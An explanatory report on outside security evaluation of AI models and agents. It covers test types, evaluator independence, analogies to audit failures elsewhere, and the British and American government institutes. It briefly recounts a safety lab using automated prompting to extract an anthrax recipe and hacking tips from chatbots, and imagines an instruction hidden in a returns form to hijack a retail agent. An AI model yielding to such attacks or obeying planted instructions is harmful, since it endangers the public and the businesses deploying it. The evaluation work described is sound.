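# Public and private third-party security evaluation of AI systems: independence, methods and how to judge the results

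## What an AI security evaluation is and who performs one

An AI security evaluation is a structured test of whether people can attack an AI system, misuse it or make it cause harm, and of how well its protections hold. AI developers run these tests on their own products. Government institutes, publicly owned laboratories, commercial firms and nonprofits also run them for people who cannot do so themselves, such as ministers, insurers and businesses choosing a product. Much of this outside work concerns frontier AI, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a private auditing profession under public oversight, sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Outside testing before a release mostly happens because developers volunteer access, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for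 danger can't keep up* (2026).

An online retailer might want an AI agent to answer its customers. It rents a language model from a large developer, writes instructions for it and connects it to the order database. The agent can read customers' messages, change delivery addresses and pay refunds of up to £100. A security evaluation of this product could mean at least five different things, partly because there are two objects to test, the language model and the agent built on it.

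### Model and system

A model is the trained neural network, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A system is an application that combines a model with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives these definitions and adds that one model can underpin many systems with quite different risks.

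If the model behind the retailer's agent can write working malware, every customer of the developer has access to that ability, including the retailer. Whether a caller can talk the agent into revealing a stranger's address depends on which database records the agent can open and what the retailer's instructions forbid, so a tester who examined only the model would learn almost nothing about that risk. Results from testing only the agent can become outdated, because the developer can change the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often update their systems without giving outside testers a chance to reassess them, and that some providers switch to weaker models at busy times without notice. They conclude that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

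Specialist outside evaluators mostly test models. Miriam Vogel, president of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies that deploy it, such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations. A retailer can therefore often find an independent report on the model it rents, but will usually have to arrange any test of its own agent.

### Five kinds of examination

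A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. The tester wants the model's best performance, so a high score indicates potential harm, but not necessarily that any protection has failed. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. Some tests are sets of questions that software grades against experts' marking schemes. Others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find a piece of text that the testers have hidden there. A third type, the uplift study, compares people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Methods for evaluating uplift are still unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US standards agency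 NIST asked for public comment on a draft about how to do it.

For the retailer, a capability result is background information. It indicates how much skilled help an attacker would gain by hijacking the agent, but not how hard the agent would be to hijack.

A safeguard test addresses that second matter by examining whether protections stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one at AISI. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In a safeguard test of the retailer's agent, a tester might ask for a refund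 on an order that never existed, or hide an instruction in a returns form to see whether the agent obeys it.

Both of those attempts are also examples of red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. Evaluators use this method to probe capabilities as well as safeguards, which is one reason press releases blur the terms. AISI distinguishes two styles. In scenario-based probing, experts work through fairly well-defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. In a test of the agent, the goal might be to obtain goods without paying. AISI found that such work gives deep insight but takes a lot of human effort, and that experts usually try each scenario only once.

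In a conventional penetration test, a practice that predates AI testing, security specialists try to break into a company's networks, websites and accounts with the owner's permission, often by combining several small weaknesses. At the retailer, they might find an unprotected administration page, or a leaked access key that would let an attacker open the order database without going through the agent. Brundage and colleagues call penetration testing mature and widely adopted, along with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common schemes for checking how a company manages information security. They consider testing for weaknesses specific to machine learning far less developed. A vendor can truthfully advertise a penetration test even if nobody tried to manipulate the model.

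An audit is broader than the other four and may contain any of them. Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and *verification* to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. An *assessment* does one or both. They define an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. The retailer's auditor would read the refund logs, find out who is authorised to raise the £100 limit, and check whether anyone acted on the last alert. Frontier AI auditing did not yet exist under the paper's demanding definition when the paper appeared in January 2026. However, Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks,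 by the nonprofit METR, among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

### First, second and third parties

The terms first, second and third party come from quality management. A first party tests what it has made. A second party is a customer, or someone else with a direct stake, who tests what a supplier offers. A third party tests something it neither made nor has a direct stake in.

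Whether a tester is a first, second or third party depends on its relationship to the system being tested. The developer is a first party when it tests its own model. The retailer is a second party when it tests that model before signing a contract, but a first party when it tests the agent it built. An outside security firm would be a third party in all of these cases, even if a retailer eager to launch paid its fee. Calling a tester a third party does not establish who pays, who chose the questions or who may read the answers.

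The familiar argument for third-party evaluation is that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework," as Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told The New York Times. Brundage and colleagues argue more specifically that developers cannot foresee all the risks of what they build and that their safety staff work under pressure to meet release dates.

A developer can work with outside experts without getting a third-party evaluation. OpenAI divides its work with external partners into independent evaluations, reviews of its methodology, and probing by subject experts whose observations feed into the company's assessment. Only the independent evaluations clearly produce third-party results. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on how the company tests and interprets risk, but the company may still do all the measuring itself. A statement that a developer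 "worked with external experts" could refer to any of these three arrangements.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Government evaluators have a public mandate to test AI. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST and was called CAISI until 2026. Both belong to an international network that, according to AISI (2026), also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

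Government research laboratories are state-owned or mainly state-funded institutions that do their own research and may also test for others. NIST is one of the few clear examples in this field. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency would supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, which is closer to a measurement service than to a security test. CAISI is also part of NIST, so the agency contains both kinds of public evaluator. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory fits the category less closely. It has published a risk framework that mentions third-party auditing, but Brundage and colleagues found it unclear whether Chinese assessments of this sort use much non-public information.

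Commercial firms sell evaluations. Some are specialists, such as Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity, and EquiStamp, which builds and runs tests of models. Others are large contractors and consultancies that have added AI to an existing business. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen as an example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators.

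The best-known nonprofits are METR, which measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Transluce, also a nonprofit, specialises in examining the inside of a model as part of an evaluation. Some nonprofits now work as embedded evaluators, with access to a developer similar to that of an employee.

Grouping these four into just public and private, as much of the policy debate does, hides too much. RAND is a private nonprofit that does much of its research under contract to the US government. Booz Allen has shareholders but also depends largely on public contracts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, among the nonprofits. By September, the website that carried Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*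 (2026) was also offering a monitoring product, Watcher. Public money reaches private researchers through more than £15 million in grants that AISI has mobilised. Public and private organisations also work on joint projects. According to NIST (2026), organisations that join its AI consortium sign a cooperative research agreement with the agency, and the consortium is restarting a group that shares approaches to measuring chemical and biological security.

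Public evaluators often have no more power over developers than private ones. AISI is part of the British government, but according to The New York Times it has no regulatory power and receives no information about how companies train their leading models. METR is a Californian nonprofit with no government behind it. Either can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Their position differs from that of a penetration tester whose client owns the system and wants the flaws found.

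### The size of the field

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred full-time employees were dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. AISI was by far the largest, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues are well placed to know, since several of them work for evaluators, but they drew on public information and called the figures approximate. The estimate also leaves out most people who do conventional security work and would not include consultants whom a firm like Accenture moves onto AI projects.

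Since then, AISI's funding has grown more visibly than its headcount. In mid-2026 the institute still reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, plus priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly two years of that budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, as The New York Times reported in May. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the British institute's annual budget is almost nine times as large, although the models both bodies most need to test come from the leading American developers.

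Among private organisations, the AI EvaluatorForum, through which evaluators agree on common standards, had eight founding members in December 2025. It had twelve by November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that month, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Demand for the same few specialists is clearly rising, and "a few hundred" is probably now too low, though it is hard to tell by how much.

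Costs are also rising. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. Knowledge of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

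### When an outsider's test deserves belief

A retailer that reads "independently tested" in a sales brochure has to ask when an outsider's test deserves belief, which depends partly on the test itself. AISI wrote in its early account that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that doubts about the science persisted nearly two years later.

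Evaluators and their critics disagree about how independent of a developer an evaluator must be. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred signatories asked that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Bak-Coleman objected that many of the Forum's own members share funders and former staff with the industry they examine.

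## What independence means and what weakens it

Accountants have argued about auditors' independence for decades, and one of the two definitions of audit quality that they cite most also works for AI. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote it from a 1981 paper by Linda DeAngelo: the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach." As a formula:

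audit quality = chance of finding a fault × chance of reporting it once found

Suppose the model behind the retailer's agent has a serious flaw, and the model's developer hires an outside tester. A specialist firm has an 80% chance of finding the flaw. But it gets most of its work from this developer, so if it finds the flaw, there is only a 50% chance it will report it plainly. The retailer's chance of hearing about the flaw is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A less skilled firm that needs nothing from the developer might have a 50% chance of finding the flaw and a 95% chance of reporting it if found, which gives the retailer a 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 chance. With these invented numbers, the retailer is slightly more likely to hear about the flaw if the developer hires the less skilled firm.

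The specialist firm would match the other tester if its chance of reporting rose from 50% to about 59%. For either tester, raising the chance of reporting by ten percentage points improves the result, but by eight points for the specialist firm and only five for the other, so independence matters most in a tester who is good at finding problems. Unfortunately, people often learn to test frontier models at the companies that build them, which can weaken their independence.

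By the same arithmetic, a clean report can prove little. Suppose 30% of models have the flaw and neither firm raises false alarms. A clean report from the specialist firm would then lower the chance that a model has the flaw from 30% to about 20%, and one from the less skilled firm would lower it to about 18%. A clean report from a tester with the specialist's skill and the other firm's candour would lower it to about 9%.

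DeAngelo's formula ignores false alarms, which a tester owned by a rival developer might be tempted to raise. It also treats finding a flaw and reporting it as separate, although a tester who fears what they might find can look less hard. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found little agreement among accountants on any definition of audit quality and derived their own from accuracy. For AI, it is still useful to separate the chance of finding a flaw from the chance of reporting it, because a tester who misses a flaw and one who keeps quiet about it publish the same clean report.

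An evaluator's competence and access mainly affect how likely it is to find a fault, and its independence mainly affects how likely it is to report one. Transparency about methods, contracts and funding helps outsiders estimate both, but disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. METR, for example, has stated that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but concludes that the organisation is not meaningfully independent.

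### Where the pressure comes from

Ownership is the easiest source of pressure to spot. If a developer owns the evaluator, the evaluator is a first party. Ownership by a competitor biases the evaluator against the developer, because the competitor profits from bad results. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's general conditions for third-party evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

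Philanthropists and developers currently pay for most AI assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues. The size of a fee probably matters less than whether it varies with the findings and how much of the evaluator's income it makes up. A large consultancy can survive losing one developer's business, but a twenty-person firm with two clients may not. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman complains that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

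A client that chooses its evaluator can shop around for a lenient one. If the client sets the scope, even a strict evaluator may write a favorable report in which every statement is true. The client can ask about biological weapons and leave out hijacked agents, or allow three days for work that needs three weeks. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate such terms privately, in one-off confidential contracts. The researchers want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking the ones the company picked.

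Apart from money, the need for future access can also weaken an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has to stay on good terms with that company. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them access. Auditors in older industries face the same pressure, but the law often requires companies in those industries to have an audit, and standard terms and regulators limit how far a company can retaliate.

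Staff members' friendships, shares and career plans can weaken an evaluator's independence. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examined, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. To show what AEF-1 allows, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator, Raggedy Andy, who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During an evaluation of the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting.

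Ties like these show that a temptation exists, but not that anyone gave in to it. Banning everyone who has worked in the industry would also shrink an already small pool of specialists. If such a ban halved the chance of finding a flaw, it would be worthwhile only if it more than doubled the chance that a flaw, once found, is reported. Brundage and colleagues prefer cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

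An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so losing an evaluation fee would barely affect it, but it might find it harder to publish a damning report on a product its staff use every day.

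Editorial control can stop a finding from reaching the public. A developer may have the right to correct errors, redact secrets, delay publication or prevent it altogether, and these powers differ greatly in effect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can check whether its opinion softened.

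State bodies don't need fees from developers, but ministers can set their priorities, cut their budgets or replace their heads. The American centre at NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which ultimately answers to the White House. Political pressure can make findings milder, but it can as easily make them harsher, especially when the model belongs to a foreign competitor.

### How inspection standards grade independence

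Other industries have turned some of these conditions into formal categories. ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for bodies that inspect products, installations and processes. According to a summary by the software company Cenosco, its 2012 edition had three types of body. A type A body is a third party. A type B body is a separate part of an organisation and inspects for its parent, such as an oil company's inspection department that checks the company's own pipes. A type C body also belongs to an organisation with other interests, but it can work for outsiders if it keeps inspection apart from its other activities. An example would be a lift manufacturer that inspects lifts for building owners.

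The 2026 edition keeps type A and merges the other two into "type non-A". NATA, an Australian accreditation body, sets out the conditions in its guide *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026). A type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what it inspects, or similar competing items. It also may not belong to a company that does, or have links with one, through shared owners, board members or contracts, that would let the company influence the result. A non-A body needs only internal safeguards. Its inspection staff must have separate responsibilities, and whoever designed or made an item may not inspect it unless the rules of a particular scheme allow it.

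Read literally, the ban on using the item would stop Accenture from inspecting Claude as a type A body. It would also stop any evaluator that writes its software with Claude or a competing model, which might leave almost no evaluators eligible. The retailer's security team would have been a type B body when it tested the retailer's agent.

Even a type A body, the strictest category of independence, can take its fee from the company it inspects, provided that it does not pay its inspectors in a way that influences the results. It must also keep what it learns confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it, so it can meet the independence requirements without telling the public anything. This is tolerable for lifts because a regulator or insurer usually sees the certificate, but most countries have no regulator that reads the confidential version of an AI evaluation.

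### Evaluators who are independent only in some respects

An unpaid nonprofit that tests each new model before release can have no financial stake in the developer and still depend on it, because its reputation, recruitment and perhaps its grants rely on getting access to the next model. Gyges makes this complaint about METR, arguing that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. How much this weakens an evaluator depends on how much the developer would suffer for restricting its access. Expelling a famous evaluator after a critical report would attract a lot of attention, but a developer could give an obscure one less time with the next model without many people noticing.

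A commercial firm might instead charge the developer a high fee under a contract that guarantees the firm's right to publish. If the developer pays a fixed fee in advance, it cannot withhold money over a finding it dislikes. Rating agencies agreed to a similar arrangement in 2008 under pressure from New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. A firm paid this way still has to think about its next contract, but it is probably freer to report than the unpaid nonprofit, at least if it has other clients. The right to publish is worth much less if the developer decides what the firm may examine, since the firm can publish only what it has found.

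The third case is a state institute whose minister promotes the AI industry. Britain comes close, because AISI belongs to a department that is also responsible for helping the technology sector grow. Such an institute's chance of reporting a flaw may depend on which developer's system has it. The chance could be 95% for a foreign laboratory with no plans to invest in the country and far lower for a company whose data centre the minister has just opened. A single grade for the institute's independence would hide that difference. A multi-year budget, legal protection for the institute's head and a fixed timetable for publication would all help, because a minister would have to break a rule to suppress a result.

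### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required since 1996 to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions on three visits a year and send the results to the regulator. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

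The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, at random, into a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
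- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but standard audits cited only 7%. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditors had at most a 12% chance of both finding and reporting a violation, although anyone with the right instrument could have found it.

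Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. This improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) reported more truthfully under the new one. The factories also responded by polluting less. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that pollution fell by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

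Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

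The finding that applies best to AI is that the same firm reported differently when its incentives changed. The remedy is harder to copy. A pollution reading has a true value that a second technician can check ten days later, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, and the developer may have changed the model between tests. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms doing much the same work, whereas AI has far fewer evaluators and they specialise. The most important difference is that factories had to submit audits or risk closure and the loss of their water and electricity, while AI developers mostly decide which evaluators get access.

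### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

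S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. This lowered the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The comparison with Moody's is convincing because a general change in the bond market would have moved Moody's ratings too.

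The same episode can be read more charitably, because a company that pays for its rating may also share more private information. After the switch, agencies that charged issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher future profits. Payment by issuers may therefore have made agencies more likely to find bad news but less likely to report it. The small agencies that still charge subscribers get no confidential information from issuers and have no regular interviews with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010).

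Readers who pay are not always neutral either, since an investor who already holds a bond wants it to get a good grade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which raters leaned towards the positions of the investors who paid them, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

The research on ratings suggests that payment by the developer would moderately bias AI evaluations, but not lead to the widespread fabrication seen in Gujarat. The bias could still be larger than in the bond market. S&P had so many issuers that it could risk offending one, while an evaluator of frontier models may have only four or five possible clients. Anyone can also check a rating agency's record after a few years by looking at which bonds defaulted, whereas a finding that a model would give little help to a terrorist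 is seldom checked against what later happens.

### Enron and Boeing

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after concealing large debts in outside partnerships, and the scandal destroyed Andersen too. Andersen's partners had seen warning signs. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, following complaints from Enron, the firm took Carl Bass off the account. Bass was an internal expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

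One scandal cannot show that consulting fees corrupt audits in general, and research on that has had mixed results. Congress still passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea. The comparison with AI is close when an evaluator also sells a developer advice, software or help with installing AI at other companies, but it has little relevance to a nonprofit that sells nothing.

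Boeing's case is about who chooses and manages the people who check a company's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these employees itself, under FAA supervision. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020 a US House committee published results from an internal survey of certifying employees that Boeing had conducted two years before the first crash. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

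Boeing's certifiers were more like a developer's internal safety team than like outside evaluators. The internal team is weaker in one respect, since Boeing's certifiers at least acted for a regulator that could ground the aircraft. Embedded evaluators fall between internal teams and outside evaluators. The developer does not employ them, but they work every day among people with a release date to meet, and the developer can usually end the arrangement.

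### Other ways to pay

Even the companies that pay their own evaluators see the problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would fund the work directly, although it thought the money should come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

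Insurers could pay for evaluations of the companies they cover. Brundage and colleagues find this attractive because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea. But an insurer cares only about losses that its policies cover, which may not include the catastrophes that worry frontier evaluators most. Some insurers have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. A developer could also shop for a lenient insurer, as it can for a lenient auditor. Insurance suits the retailer better, since its likely losses are false refunds and leaked addresses, which an insurer can price.

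Under a levy, every large developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. No company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. According to Brundage and colleagues, even a small levy could pay for the field to expand substantially. It would be difficult to decide who runs the fund. An industry body would probably have the largest developers on its board, and they would then choose their evaluators collectively.

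A regulator could run the pool instead, so that developers no longer chose or paid their evaluators. But this would expose evaluators to political direction, and the regulator would need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Plans for an independent body to select rating agencies faced the same problem. Any benchmark for choosing among agencies might have encouraged them to copy one another or tailor their methods to it. AI evaluators would be even harder to rank, because few findings about AI risk are ever clearly tested.

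Random assignment prevents companies from shopping for an auditor, and it can work even if the company being audited pays. When Gujarat extended its reforms across the state in 2015, software began assigning auditors to factories, which paid a fixed price, according to J-PAL. In AI, a lottery could assign biologists to test a coding agent, which would be worse than letting the developer choose. Developers would also object to sharing their most valuable secrets with a randomly chosen organisation. A lottery among a few qualified teams for each kind of risk would be more realistic, if the field had enough of them.

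Business customers could also pay for evaluations, as investors once did for ratings. But each customer would prefer that someone else pay, and the developer would have little reason to give the customers' tester confidential access.

Attempts to change how rating agencies are paid have made little progress. Lardner, writing for the think tank Demos, proposed a fee on securities transactions to fund an independent office that would assign agencies at random. By January 2012, nobody had implemented any of the seven alternative payment models, according to *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Slightly more letters to the SEC opposed all such models than supported random assignment, with opponents citing the cost and the risk of replacing one set of conflicts with another. That December, the law firm Orrick reported, the SEC sent Congress its own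 study, which recommended a roundtable. Issuers still pay for most ratings. Gujarat's reform succeeded under a regulator that had asked for the research and already had the power to impose the result, but most countries have no such regulator for AI evaluation.

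## Government evaluators and laboratories: mandates, funding and political independence

AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, depend on developers for access to unreleased models and on politicians for their funding and instructions. Neither has enforcement powers like those the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission.

### The British institute

AISI grew out of the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It hired some of its 100 or more technical staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. An opinion piece from CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that these hires helped the institute win the companies' trust.

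The institute has access to unreleased models under agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It cannot stop these companies from releasing a model with a flaw it has reported, or impose decisions on governments, including its own.

AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA also reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This suggests that its testers are capable, and the GPT-5 case shows that a developer will sometimes act on their findings. But if every model has gaps, a buyer learns little just from knowing that AISI tested one, and nobody knows how many gaps the testers missed.

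AISI publishes many of its methods and findings, partly through Inspect, its free testing software. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only evaluator outside the United States to get access. Within a week, it published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Without that warning, other governments would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account or on American assessments they might never see. Some details have to stay private, since publishing a working route to a biological weapon, for example, would be reckless.

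The CEPA piece praising AISI is by a Google public policy fellow, and AISI tests Google's models, so the praise needs some support from elsewhere. The piece cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which called AISI's work "world-leading".

AISI and its American counterpart helped found the international network of institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It had the same ten members in 2026. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. According to NIST, the network publishes guidance on testing. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

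### The American centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave it its present mandate as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. A later secretary could presumably change the mandate with another instruction.

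The centre has agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

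Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and conduct joint research with their developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to explain how to attack a power station, so the tester would not learn whether it could.

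Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so testers can ask questions based on secret information, though they may have to keep the answers secret. The results go mainly to government officials and the developers, who may use them to improve their products.

The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluations of AI systems during procurement. As a buyer, the government is a second party, so its interests are closer to a customer's than those of an agency that only studies threats would be.

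The centre has a small budget and no stable leadership. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISSI, and other staff have left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. It is unusual for a company to request this for its own examiner, although a better-staffed centre might also finish its tests sooner.

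In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

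At least one assessment seems to have been unaffected by the order. NIST's website lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after the press first reported the halt. Perhaps the order covered only American models, or officials made an exception. Either way, a retailer could read about the weaknesses of a Chinese model but not about those of the American model it was more likely to rent.

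### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

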